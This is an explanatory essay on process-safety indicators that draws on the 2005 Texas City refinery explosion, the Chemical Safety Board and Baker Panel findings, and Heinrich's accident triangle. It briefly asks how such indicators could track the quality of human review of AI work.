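# Leading and lagging safety indicators in the process industries, and what they teach about measuring human review of AI work

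## Two kinds of safety and two kinds of indicator

Oil refineries, chemical plants, gas works and other sites in the process industries heat, pressurise, mix and react large quantities of material. Their managers want to know whether a site is becoming safer or more dangerous before a disaster happens. They therefore track safety indicators, which are numbers collected at regular intervals, such as injuries per hour worked, leaks per year or the share of alarm tests done on time. An indicator can mislead them because it measures the wrong hazard or because it arrives too late, and people often confuse these two faults. Both came under scrutiny after March 2005, when an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170 at a site whose injury rate was a third of the industry average.

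### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety means controlling hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents. A refinery operator who slips on an oily stair and breaks a wrist has had a personal safety accident. Process safety means controlling hazards from the plant's own materials and energy, which can cause fires, explosions and many deaths at once. If corrosion thins a pipe wall until it splits, and the escaping vapour drifts to a running engine and ignites, that is a process safety accident, and its victims may include people sitting in an office. The vapour's escape is also a loss of containment, which means any unplanned escape of material from pipes, tanks or vessels, whether or not it does harm.

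After the Texas City explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James A. Baker III. According to the Panel, personal and process hazards need different protection. A personal hazard is usually close to the worker, who has at least nominal control over it, and the protections are few and simple, such as a machine guard, protective equipment and some training. Process hazards arise in complex systems with many controls, including physical ones such as barriers and alarms, as well as procedures, supervision and the operators' experience. Process hazards can also be harder to notice, since a worker can see a wet floor but cannot see that a relief valve has seized just by walking past it.

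Most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company controls those hazards. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes this point in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009). His example is Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, which had an impeccable record on injuries that led to time off work but managed its major hazards poorly before it exploded. He adds that no one in the airline industry would judge the risk of a crash by how often airline staff are injured at work.

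Personal and process safety are still related. The Baker Panel believed that weak management systems lie behind most accidents of both kinds. In *The impact of the BP baker report*, Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011) surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Of the 331 respondents who had read at least some of the Panel's report, 77% thought personal and process safety were positively related, and 12% thought they were unrelated. These are opinions from the small minority of subscribers who replied, but they are compatible with what the Panel found. Careless managers may neglect both ladders and pipes, but a company can also focus its attention and bonuses on ladder safety and reduce its injury rate while its pipes corrode.

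### How an accident gets past several safeguards

A safeguard is equipment, a procedure or a check meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Many authors call it a "barrier" or "control". Dangerous plants have several safeguards in a row. For example, operators filling a tank with petrol watch a gauge and stop the pump when the tank is full. If they don't stop it in time, an alarm sounds. If they miss the alarm, an automatic valve shuts off the flow, and if the valve sticks, a wall around the tank catches the spill. Petrol spreads across the site only if all four safeguards fail on the same occasion.

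The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. In his version for doctors, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom matters, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. The effects of active failures are usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, alarms nobody trusts and procedures nobody can follow, come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and may lie dormant for years. A particular slip is hard to foresee, but people can find and repair a latent condition before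 it contributes to an accident, so it is worth trying to measure safety before one happens.

In an invented example, each of the tank's four safeguards fails one time in ten, independently of the others, so all four fail together in one overfilling out of 10,000. If maintenance then declines until each fails three times in ten, all four fail together in 81 overfillings out of 10,000, yet the site may still go years without a fire. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a single budget cut or an exhausted night shift can weaken every safeguard at once. Someone who tested the alarm and the valve would notice the decline much sooner than someone who waited for a fire.

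### The injury rate

The usual American measure of workplace safety is the injury rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, gives the formula:

injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A recordable case is, roughly, an injury or illness that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. The 200,000 hours represent 100 employees working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is close to the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. In the Bureau's example, a firm of 200 people has 7 cases in 400,000 hours, so its rate is 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.5. Dividing by hours lets a small firm compare itself with a large one.

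Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers, 4 million working hours a year and 20 recordable cases a year, which makes a rate of 1.0. Suppose also that the plant's condition will lead to an explosion about once in fifty years, and that an explosion would injure 100 people. Averaged over the fifty years, that adds two cases a year, which raises the average rate from 1.0 to 1.1. But the explosion adds nothing to the rate until the year it happens, when the rate jumps to 6.0, too late to serve as a warning.

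Suppose also that neglect doubles the risk, to one explosion in twenty-five years. The chance of getting through a decade without one drops from about 82% to about 66%. The neglected plant will still probably go the decade without an explosion, and if it does, its injury rate over that time will look the same as the sound plant's. A committee of the US National Academies gave the same warning in *Assessment of Other Metrics Potentially Applicable to Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities*, which says that good safety figures may reflect the "chance avoidance of rare events".

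In a company as large as BP, an explosion may not visibly change the injury rate even in the year it occurs. According to BP's *Health & Safety Data*, the company-wide injury rate was 0.53 in both 2004 and 2005, the year of Texas City. Recordable cases fell from 1,513 to 1,471, while deaths in BP's workforce rose from 11 to 27. Those figures imply some 555 million hours worked in 2005, so 170 additional injuries would raise the rate by only about 0.06, less than the 0.08 by which ordinary improvement had lowered it in 2004.

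Other measures did worsen in the bad year. BP's cumulative figures imply that the rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by about a third, and that deaths per hour worked more than doubled. The recordable rate is unusually insensitive to severity because it gives every case the same weight, so a death, if included, counts as much as a cut that needs stitches. The Bureau's instructions cover only nonfatal cases, but a worksheet from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, adds in the column for deaths, and BP also included them.

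### Leading and lagging indicators

The injury rate is a lagging indicator, meaning that it counts things that have already gone wrong. A leading indicator measures the condition or upkeep of safeguards before an accident. The Baker Panel gave the number of unexpected losses of containment as an example of a lagging indicator, and the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection as a leading one. It added that good leading indicators don't guarantee safety, since equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. Authors disagree about exactly where the line between the two falls, but these rough definitions are enough to begin with.

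That point is Hopkins's. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging is one question, and whether it concerns personal or process safety is another. Hopkins sets them against each other in a two-by-two table, to which examples can be added:

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal safety** | Share of workplace safety audits done on schedule | Injury rate |
| **Process safety** | Share of pressure vessels overdue for inspection | Losses of containment per year |

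"Use leading indicators" and "measure process safety" are therefore different pieces of advice, and a company can follow either without the other. A company that starts counting its supervisors' talks on ladders and lifting has added a leading indicator but learned nothing new about its pipes. It would learn a good deal about them by counting leaks, even though that is a lagging indicator.

Hopkins thought that even the Baker Panel had confused the two questions when it blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators. He argued that the problem with a figure such as days lost to injury was that it measured personal safety. The Panel itself recommended that BP count fires, explosions and hazardous releases, which are all lagging indicators.

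Hopkins asks whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. The answer depends on the size of the organization being measured. A death rate makes sense for a whole industry and perhaps for a very large company, but a single site may go many years without a death. Major explosions are too rare to give a rate at any one refinery, whereas leaks may be frequent enough. He advises moving back along the chain of events that leads to a disaster only as far as necessary to find events frequent enough to count. Events that are too unusual or too few to count still deserve attention as warnings. For example, an episode of unusual cold in the plant before the Longford explosion would have been useless as a statistic, but it should have caused serious concern.

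### Heinrich's triangle

Managers once expected the number of sprains and cuts to indicate the risk of explosions, partly because of a famous diagram. In a 1931 book, the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich proposed that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury, as the magazine Safety+Health recounts in *Examining the foundation*. Drawn with the major injury at the top, the numbers form a triangle. Hollnagel (2015) dates the first version to 1929 and also reproduces a later one, based on about 1.75 million reported accidents in 21 groups of industries. The later version has one major injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without loss. Its moral was that it was foolish to spend all one's effort on the few events at the top.

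The triangle's shape is sound, and *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds something like it in most countries' accident statistics. The error is to infer from the ratio that minor accidents are precursors of major ones, so that a site with fewer twisted ankles must be less likely to have an explosion. Hopkins credits the safety researcher Andrew Hale with identifying this error. In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, Hale (2001) called the belief that one can prevent major accidents by studying minor ones "only partly true". In a second article with the same main title, Hale (2002) wrote that the belief rested on careless reasoning, that the limited research did not support it, and that it could lead companies to misdirect their safety efforts. Manuele (2011) also calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same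 degree, though he blames Heinrich's own work for the myth.

A triangle built from general accident statistics pools many kinds of accident. Trips and strains can make up much of the base, while falls from height, electrocutions and explosions make up the top. In that case, a campaign that halves trips will shrink the base without reducing the accidents at the top. There is some direct evidence that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes. In *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, Salminen, Saari and colleagues investigated 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, and found that the fatal ones differed from the rest in both type and contributing factors. The sample is small, and because it includes only serious accidents, it tests only the upper part of the triangle.

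The belief is more plausible within a single kind of accident. A leak that ignites and one that doesn't may both result from the same corroded pipe and the same missed inspection. Hale (2002) accepts that minor events can point to a major accident, provided someone has worked out explicitly how one would develop into the other. On that reasoning, the triangle for a refinery explosion has leaks and failed alarms at its base, and twisted ankles belong to a different triangle. Yet *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) reports that people still take occupational accident rates as a sign of process safety, with Heinrich's pyramid as the unspoken justification.

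### Checking the work of AI

People increasingly hand work to AI systems and check the results. Like any safeguard, this check can fail, for instance when reviewers are hurried or have grown too trusting. Most of the work they approve causes no visible trouble, just as most days at a badly maintained refinery pass without a fire, so a clean record may be due as much to luck as to careful reading. Which measurements would show that the checking is getting worse before a serious error gets through?

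## What Texas City's records showed before the explosion

The Texas City refinery kept several measurements of its safeguards, and these were getting worse in the years before the explosion. Managers paid much more attention to the injury rate, which kept improving. The fullest account of both is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board's staff conducted 370 interviews, read more than 30,000 documents and examined five years of data from the refinery's control system.

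### How the tower overflowed

The accident happened in a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators were restarting part of the unit after maintenance, including a 170-foot distillation tower. The tower heats a mixture of liquids so that the lighter ones rise as vapour while the heavier ones drain from the bottom. The operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for over three hours while none drained out. After a muddled exchange about which storage tanks were full, the control-room operator believed he should keep the outlet valve shut. The control system showed flow in and flow out on separate screens, which made the imbalance easy to miss.

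He judged the level from an instrument that covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and could not register anything above about nine feet. The night shift had already filled the tower past that point. Once liquid covered the instrument completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its height, and the liquid became less dense as it warmed. The reading therefore drifted down while the tower filled up:

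| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated, so these readings looked right to him. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about eight feet, but it had failed unnoticed during the night. The glass gauge on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for years. Staff had reported before the startup that the level instrument was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair because the maintenance schedule left too little time.

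Liquid finally began to drain at 12:59 p.m. As it left, it heated the liquid coming in, and the contents of the tower swelled until they spilled over the top into a pipe leading down to three relief valves, which open when the pressure gets too high. The weight of liquid in the pipe forced the valves open for six minutes. About 52,000 gallons flowed towards a drum with a 113-foot stack that was open to the air. The stack had no flare to burn escaping gas before it could form a cloud. The drum filled up and liquid shot from the top of the stack. At 1:20 p.m. the vapour exploded, probably after reaching an idling pickup truck.

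All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near office trailers, and none of them were needed for the startup. BP had placed the trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum for the convenience of maintenance crews.

### Two records of the same refinery

Texas City's injury record looked good in the years before 2005, even though its leaks and repairs gave reason for alarm. The table shows both records, using figures that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board collected.

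| | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| **2002** | An internal study rated personal safety as excellent | 399 losses of containment; action closure rate of 95%; the same study warned of a possible major accident |
| **2003** | Auditors found personal safety strong | The same auditors found equipment in poor condition and safety actions long overdue |
| **2004** | The site reported its "best ever" injury rate in July | 607 losses of containment; action closure rate of 79%; 79th of 82 US refineries for mechanical availability; three deaths |
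| **Early 2005** | On 17 March the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance might be the best ever | On 15 March the site's safety plan forecast that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months |

The action closure rate is the share of corrective actions from audits and investigations that staff finish by their due date. Texas City's target was 90%, but by the end of 2004 the site had closed only 33% of the actions that followed process safety incidents. Mechanical availability is the share of time that equipment is fit to run and not down for maintenance. Texas City ranked last on this measure among the 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast and near the bottom nationally.

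The three deaths came from two accidents. In May 2004 a contractor died in a fall inside a tower, a personal safety accident. In September hot water and steam burned two workers to death when they opened a pipe they thought was isolated. A fire in March had killed nobody but caused $30 million of damage. Because BP's injury rate counted a death as one more case, the site could report its best rate ever two months after the fatal fall.

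Losses of containment rose by 52% in two years, but a count of leaks also rises when people report more of them. Here the refinery's condition probably did get worse, since equipment availability worsened over the same period and the costs of accidents were high. None of these numbers was specific to the tower that overflowed or the trailers beside it. They showed that the refinery was in poor condition, but three other refineries ranked even lower for availability. The Baker Panel later found serious weaknesses at BP's other four US refineries, and none of those had suffered a disaster on this scale. The figures justified a close look at Texas City, but no one could have used them to predict where or when an accident would happen.

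### Bonuses and the action closure rate

BP based 50% of refinery staff's bonus on costs and 10% on safety, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Senior managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20%. The safety part of these contracts covered deaths, injuries, days away from work and vehicle accidents. The site's process safety staff tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of action items, but by 2004 nobody's bonus depended on any of these.

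Until 2003 the bonus formula included the action closure rate. The site's process safety manager observed that the rate had fallen since BP removed it from the formula, and records show a drop from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. It is plausible that the removal may have caused the drop, but Texas City also had budget pressure and a rapid turnover of managers in those years. Three years of data from one site cannot separate the effect of the bonus from those and other changes.

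It is also unclear how much good work the 95% represented. People whose pay depends on closing actions may close some only on paper, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a habit of ticking boxes throughout the refinery. Removing the incentive may have reduced the number of repairs, of actions closed only on paper, or both. To find out, someone would have had to inspect a sample of the closed actions to see whether the work was done.

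In March 2005 the site's operations manager told a BP executive that the closure rate was a concern, and the refinery added it to its official goals. The explosion happened before anyone reported a result. Three people had died at the refinery in the previous year, but in March its head thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had led a senior executive to raise the site's bonus scores, which increased everyone's payout.

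### What the records missed

The control system had stored data on 19 startups of the tower between April 2000 and the accident, including the one that day. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators overfilled the tower on purpose because they knew that too little liquid could damage a furnace, but BP had not trained them in the dangers of too much. In two startups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened. Nobody treated any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal, and engineers and supervisors told investigators that they had not known about the deviations.

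BP had software that recorded when equipment ran outside its safe limits, so that managers could see how often this happened and for how long. But nobody had activated the feature that sent them the reports. Even with the reports, managers would have learned nothing about this tower's level, because nobody had set an upper limit for it.

The investigators also found eight serious incidents involving the stack between 1994 and 2004, six of which produced clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level. Three were not in any BP database. Staff recorded the other five as environmental releases, and the site investigated only two as safety incidents. Someone looking for explosion risks might not notice a leak recorded as an environmental release.

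Other incidents went unreported because people feared the consequences, a problem the site's 2005 safety plan listed as a major risk. In January 2005 the maintenance manager wrote that Texas City still had some way to go to leave its punitive culture behind. In 2004, after a review found that people were breaking safety rules, the head of the refinery had stepped up punishments to create what he called a "culture of discipline". Workers also said they felt blamed when they got hurt. If some of them didn't report injuries for that reason, the refinery's excellent injury rate was partly the result of underreporting.

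Some of the records were false. On the day before the explosion, technicians had started to test the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. The supervisor then initialled the startup procedure to show that the tests were complete. Auditors also found that only 25% of the unit's operators had received annual appraisals in 2004, although the personnel record of the employee responsible listed the figure as 100%. An indicator that counted signatures would have shown a perfect score in both cases.

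Due dates could also mislead. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes a Board official as saying that a legally required study of relief valves was 12 years overdue on the day of the explosion. But the refinery's action item to review the unit's relief valves was due on 31 March 2005. A closure rate based on that date would have counted the review as on time when the unit exploded.

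### What managers knew

Better indicators might have revealed the bad startups and missing tests, but they would have added much less to what managers already knew about the refinery's general condition. In 2002 a new director, whose responsibilities included Texas City, found its equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. It documented more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, found many inspections overdue and warned of a major accident. BP's executives in London saw the results, and one asked how the site had got into such a state. A second study attributed this to a decade of falling maintenance spending, including a 41% drop from 1992 to 1999.

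The warnings continued in 2004. In August the process safety manager told the plant's managers that process safety accidents at Texas City had caused $136 million of losses so far that year, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries. At a meeting in November, the refinery's leaders showed the supervisors photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. They said in one slide that Texas City was not a safe place to work. The actions they proposed were mostly about following work rules, although many of the deaths had come from process safety accidents.

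Late that year the director, who by then ran the refinery, hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to find out what staff thought about safety. Its researchers surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers blamed accidents mainly on pressure to produce, lack of time and understaffing. They thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophes. The consultants had never seen such intense worry about a disaster among the people closest to the equipment. Staff opinions may have reflected other grievances against their managers, but contractors, who could compare Texas City with nearby plants, also pointed out hazards they did not see elsewhere.

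The consultants also heard that seat belts got attention because injuries counted for or against a manager immediately, while the results of neglected maintenance might not appear until someone else had the job. That was a reasonable expectation at Texas City, where the refinery had gone through nine plant managers since 1997.

The refinery's leaders accepted the Telos findings in January 2005. In February they presented them to two senior BP executives, along with the three deaths and the poor closure rate. BP did not intervene further. Its vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered doing so but decided against it because injury rates had improved. This is only one executive's account, and a misleading injury rate may have been easier to blame than the budget. If the account is accurate, the injury rate not only failed to show the danger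 but also contributed to the executives' decision to wait, despite the other warnings they had received.

BP had also been cutting the refinery's spending. In 1999 it told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City nearly did. In late 2004, after the three deaths, executives asked for another 25% off the following year's budget. The head of the refinery objected and got less than half of the cut restored. Some of the cuts affected the control room. The training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight and had no simulators for the unit's operators to practise handling emergencies. An internal review had called for two control-room operators during startups, but on 23 March one man was starting up the tower while running two other units.

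Cost also affected decisions about the stack. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said when it announced its findings that a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. The Baker Panel did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs, but it thought the company had not always provided enough.

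American rules did not require BP to assess the safety effects of such cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to change this and called for a national standard on process safety indicators. In March 2025 the Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reported that 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations had been closed, with only the request to OSHA still open.

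### The warning from Grangemouth

BP had already learned from an earlier set of accidents that injury figures were a poor guide to process safety. In 2000 its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents within a short time. The chief executive promised in the company magazine that BP would learn from them. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated and reported in 2003 that BP had put too much emphasis on short-term costs and lacked a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents.

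In 2004, a year before the explosion, three of BP's process safety engineers wrote in an article that figures such as days away from work gave no good indication of process safety. They advised companies to develop separate indicators for major hazards. One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City, where bonuses depended on the kind of measure they had criticized.

His knowledge did not change how BP ran its refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth. After merging with Amoco, which had owned the refinery, BP broke up a central process safety group, which had reported to a senior vice president, and left most process safety work to individual sites. The specialists who understood the problem had little influence over budgets or bonuses.

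### Inspections guided by injury rates

The American regulator, OSHA, had similarly overlooked the risk of catastrophe. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted afterwards that the petrochemical industry had fewer injuries than manufacturing as a whole, and it promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when deciding where to inspect. In 1992 it introduced a process safety rule, along with a thorough type of inspection that could take weeks or months.

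OSHA then made little use of this type of inspection. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine planned ones in the industries with the greatest hazards, none of them at an oil refinery. State agencies carried out 48, six of them at refineries. During the 1990s OSHA also began to collect injury figures from individual workplaces, and the Board thought this had probably made injury rates more important in choosing sites. A refinery with a third of the average injury rate would have been unlikely to be chosen.

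OSHA also had too few people who could do process safety inspections, so better targeting alone would not have solved the problem. One of its officials said that the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team was in Houston and had three or four inspectors. In Britain, by comparison, specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections at each of the country's nine refineries.

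In the years before the explosion, OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, under a local programme in 1998. Its other inspections followed accidents, complaints or referrals. Over 20 years, at least ten people died there and OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties. After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP over $21 million. Many of the problems had existed for years, so a thorough inspection could probably have found them earlier.

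According to the Texas Tribune, none of the 15 deaths from the explosion appears in the federal count for oil refining that year, because the government classified contractors by their own employer's industry.

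## The Baker Panel's review of BP's five US refineries

In August 2005, five months after the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued its first urgent recommendation, which asked BP to appoint an independent panel to review safety at all five of its US refineries. The Texas City refinery had just had two more serious incidents, both of which forced people living nearby to take shelter. BP agreed, paid for the review and announced the panel's 11 members in October.

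A former US Secretary of State chaired the Baker Panel. The other members included chemical engineers, a trade union safety official, a psychologist who had worked on air crashes and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Bowman told Congress that the Board had wanted experts from other dangerous fields, such as nuclear energy and submarines (Bowman, 2007, *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*).

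The Panel's charter required it to assess BP's safety culture and how well the company oversaw safety at its refineries in Texas City, Carson (California), Cherry Point (Washington), Toledo (Ohio) and Whiting (Indiana). The Panel was not to assign blame or repeat the Board's investigation into the causes of the explosion. Its report, published in January 2007, therefore describes how BP managed process safety, mostly as the Panel found it in 2006.

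### How the Panel worked

The Panel and its staff visited every refinery, held a public meeting near each one, interviewed more than 700 people and examined over 340,000 pages of documents. Workers spoke to the staff without anyone from BP or the union in the room, but BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers. BP also withheld some documents, including individual performance contracts, though it supplied examples or described their contents.

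Consultants carried out technical reviews to check whether the refineries followed their safety procedures or only had them on paper. Teams of five or six spent two weeks at each refinery except Texas City, where the Panel relied mainly on an audit that BP had agreed to in its settlement with OSHA. The consultants examined a sample of equipment and records, and once they found a weakness in one area, they moved on to the next. Their findings are good evidence that weaknesses existed but cannot show what share of the equipment was in poor condition.

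In May 2006 the Panel also asked employees and contractors whether they agreed with 65 statements about process safety. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) replied, with rates ranging from 65% at Whiting to 76% at Texas City. The overall response rate is high for a voluntary survey, but the answers are perceptions, and some people may have had no first-hand knowledge of what they were judging. Nobody had used the questionnaire before, so the Panel could compare BP's refineries with each other but not with earlier years or other companies.

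### Trust in the injury rate

The Panel's central finding was that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Evidence for this came from interviews with senior managers and from the measures in three of BP's annual safety reports for 2005: one on refining, one on refining and marketing together, and one for the board committee that oversaw safety.

| Report for 2005 | Injuries, deaths and vehicle accidents | Everything else |
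|---|---|---|
| **Refining** | 4 measures | Oil spills, energy use, greenhouse gases, emission cuts |
| **Refining and marketing** | 7 measures | Completion of action items, two measures of spills, a health programme |
| **Board committee** | 3 measures | Uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gases, fines |

All three reports covered the year of the explosion, and BP finished the one for the board committee in July 2006. In that report, BP told the directors that its performance, excluding Texas City, was in line with its past improvement.

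The Panel was slightly too harsh about these reports. It classed oil spills as an environmental measure in the first report but as relevant to process safety in the second. It also gave no credit for the uncontrolled releases in the third, although BP's 2006 definition of them amounts to losses of containment. The directors therefore had at least one relevant number, but it covered the whole company, so they could not have used it to single out a refinery.

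The Panel suspected that other companies also relied on injury rates, because OSHA required employers to record injuries but had no similar requirement for process safety measures. The Panel had no comparable evidence from other companies, so it could not judge whether BP was better or worse than its competitors.

### Leaks and near misses

BP's refineries did keep some process safety figures. In 2005 Toledo recorded 99 losses of containment. Excluding Texas City, where the explosion and a hurricane had disrupted the year's operations, Carson had the next highest number, 17. Toledo was also much smaller than Carson. Based on workforce numbers in the Panel's survey, Toledo had about 13 losses per 100 workers and Carson about one. Texas City's 607 losses in 2004 also come to about 13 per 100. Workforce is a crude measure of a refinery's size, but without some such adjustment Toledo's 99 losses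 look minor beside Texas City's 607.

Toledo's high count is probably not due to conscientious reporting, because BP's assessors had found in 2002 that staff there felt reluctant to report some incidents, or even discouraged from reporting them. But BP recorded six major incidents at both Toledo and Carson between 2000 and 2005. This comparison is rough, because BP's definition of a major incident included large financial losses and trouble with regulators as well as deaths.

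The Panel also looked at near misses, meaning events that did no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. It compared the average number that each refinery reported in a year with the average number of major incidents. Cherry Point reported about 1,770 near misses for every major incident, Texas City 541, Whiting 169, Toledo 48 and Carson 36. The Panel thought it unlikely that the refineries differed so much, and concluded that some were failing to notice or report near misses.

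This reasoning reverses Heinrich's triangle by treating a narrow base as a sign of poor reporting. The ratios are shaky, because Cherry Point's depends on a single major incident in six years, and BP said that Carson recorded several hundred risky actions in a separate programme. BP's count of "high potential" incidents, whose most serious probable outcome was a major incident, is more convincing evidence. Texas City reported five of these and 14 major incidents over the six years, and a refinery is unlikely to have had fewer narrow escapes than major incidents.

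The survey supported the suspicion of underreporting. At every refinery, more than half of the contractors agreed that workers generally didn't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses. Among operators, the share who agreed ranged from 18% at Cherry Point to 47% at Texas City. Safety staff were often less likely to agree than the people doing the work. At Cherry Point, 8% of full-time health, safety and environment staff agreed, compared with 40% of maintenance workers and 56% of contractors.

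### Counting overdue inspections

The Panel used the share of equipment overdue for inspection as its example of a leading indicator, but BP's refineries counted different things. Inspectors check pipes for corrosion by measuring wall thickness at fixed points, and one piping system may have hundreds or thousands of these points. At the end of 2005, Toledo reported 1,803 overdue points, while Carson reported 363 overdue systems, each containing many overdue points. The figures therefore did not show which refinery had the larger backlog, even though Toledo's number was higher.

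Whiting counted both ways:

| Date | Overdue piping systems | Overdue measuring points |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | 442 | 68,164 |
| End of 2004 | 881 | 60,030 |
| End of 2005 | 250 | 51,870 |
| June 2006 | 70 | 4,060 |

In 2004 the backlog doubled by one count and fell 12% by the other. In 2005 it fell by both counts, 72% by one and 14% by the other. BP's total for all kinds of overdue inspections at Whiting in 2005 included systems but left out points, and came to 305. Toledo's method would have given a total of nearly 52,000.

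The steep fall in 2006 is hard to interpret. Whiting had more than 250,000 measuring points, and in March the consultants found that a fifth of them were overdue. BP later decided that many of the points were unnecessary or not critical to safety, so some of the improvement may have come from shortening the list. BP also gave the Panel inconsistent figures for Whiting's pipes three times before it sent corrected ones in December, explaining that the maintenance database had miscounted. The corrected figures were better, but Whiting's managers had relied on a faulty database for years.

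Texas City's figures for overdue inspections would have been falsely reassuring. The total fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 at the end of 2004, three months before the explosion. Some categories are missing for the early years, so the totals may not cover the same equipment. The categories were the same in 2003 and 2004, but the total rose by only 9% between those years while overdue tank inspections rose from 9 to 342. A fall in overdue relief valve tests offset much of the increase. Like the injury rate, the total doesn't reflect severity, since an overdue inspection counts the same however dangerous the equipment is.

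### Cherry Point's near-perfect record

According to the figures BP gave the Panel, Cherry Point had no overdue inspections at the end of any year from 2000 to 2004, and five at the end of 2005. But BP's own auditors had found 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels past their inspection dates there in July 2002. The figures are year-end counts, so the refinery may have cleared that backlog by December. In 2006, however, the consultants found several vessels overdue for inspection, numerous overdue piping inspections, and missing paperwork for some completed inspections.

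They also judged that Cherry Point did not test its relief valves often enough. A site can have few overdue tests because it tests promptly or because it has set long intervals between tests, and the number overdue does not show which. The Panel questioned whether Cherry Point's data were valid or comparable with the other refineries'.

There is no sign that anyone at Cherry Point falsified the figures. The Panel thought the refinery had a very open and trusting atmosphere, and staff there reported many more near misses than staff at Carson or Toledo. A good safety culture evidently did not guarantee good inspection data.

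### Repairs finished on paper

The action closure rate at Texas City did not show whether staff were finishing repairs or only closing the records. The Panel found evidence that staff at other refineries were only closing the records. In 2002 Cherry Point's records showed every recommendation from the previous audit as complete, yet the auditors had to repeat two of them. In 2005 the next audit team found that the refinery had closed an action to test its firefighting water systems without testing them in two units. The team wrote that staff had closed it with "intent of compliance—not actual compliance". At Carson, staff closed audit actions once they had a plan for the work, before anyone had done it.

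Generous deadlines caused a different problem, because they kept old actions from counting as overdue. In 2005 Carson had about 200 open actions from studies of process hazards, and only three were overdue, although some had been open for more than eight years. The refinery would have seemed to be keeping up with its safety work if judged by the share of actions overdue, but the average age of the open actions would have been a more accurate measure.

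At Whiting, routine checks repeatedly found a problem that nobody fixed. Some relief valves sit above a rupture disk, a thin barrier that should burst when the pressure below gets too high. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, the disk may not burst when it should. In March 2006 the consultants found such pressure on a tower at the refinery. Operators had recorded it at seven of the tower's eight disks in every quarterly log for two years.

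BP fixed these disks quickly and alerted its other refineries. In November 2006, however, Indiana's workplace safety regulator alleged similar faults in another part of Whiting. The Panel did not investigate the allegation.

### What reached the board

Each refinery manager sent an annual safety report to the head of refining, whose staff combined the five US reports with those from refineries in other countries. The next report combined refining with marketing, and a final summary covered the whole company. That summary no longer had figures for individual refineries, so a director could not have seen that Toledo was leaking more each year.

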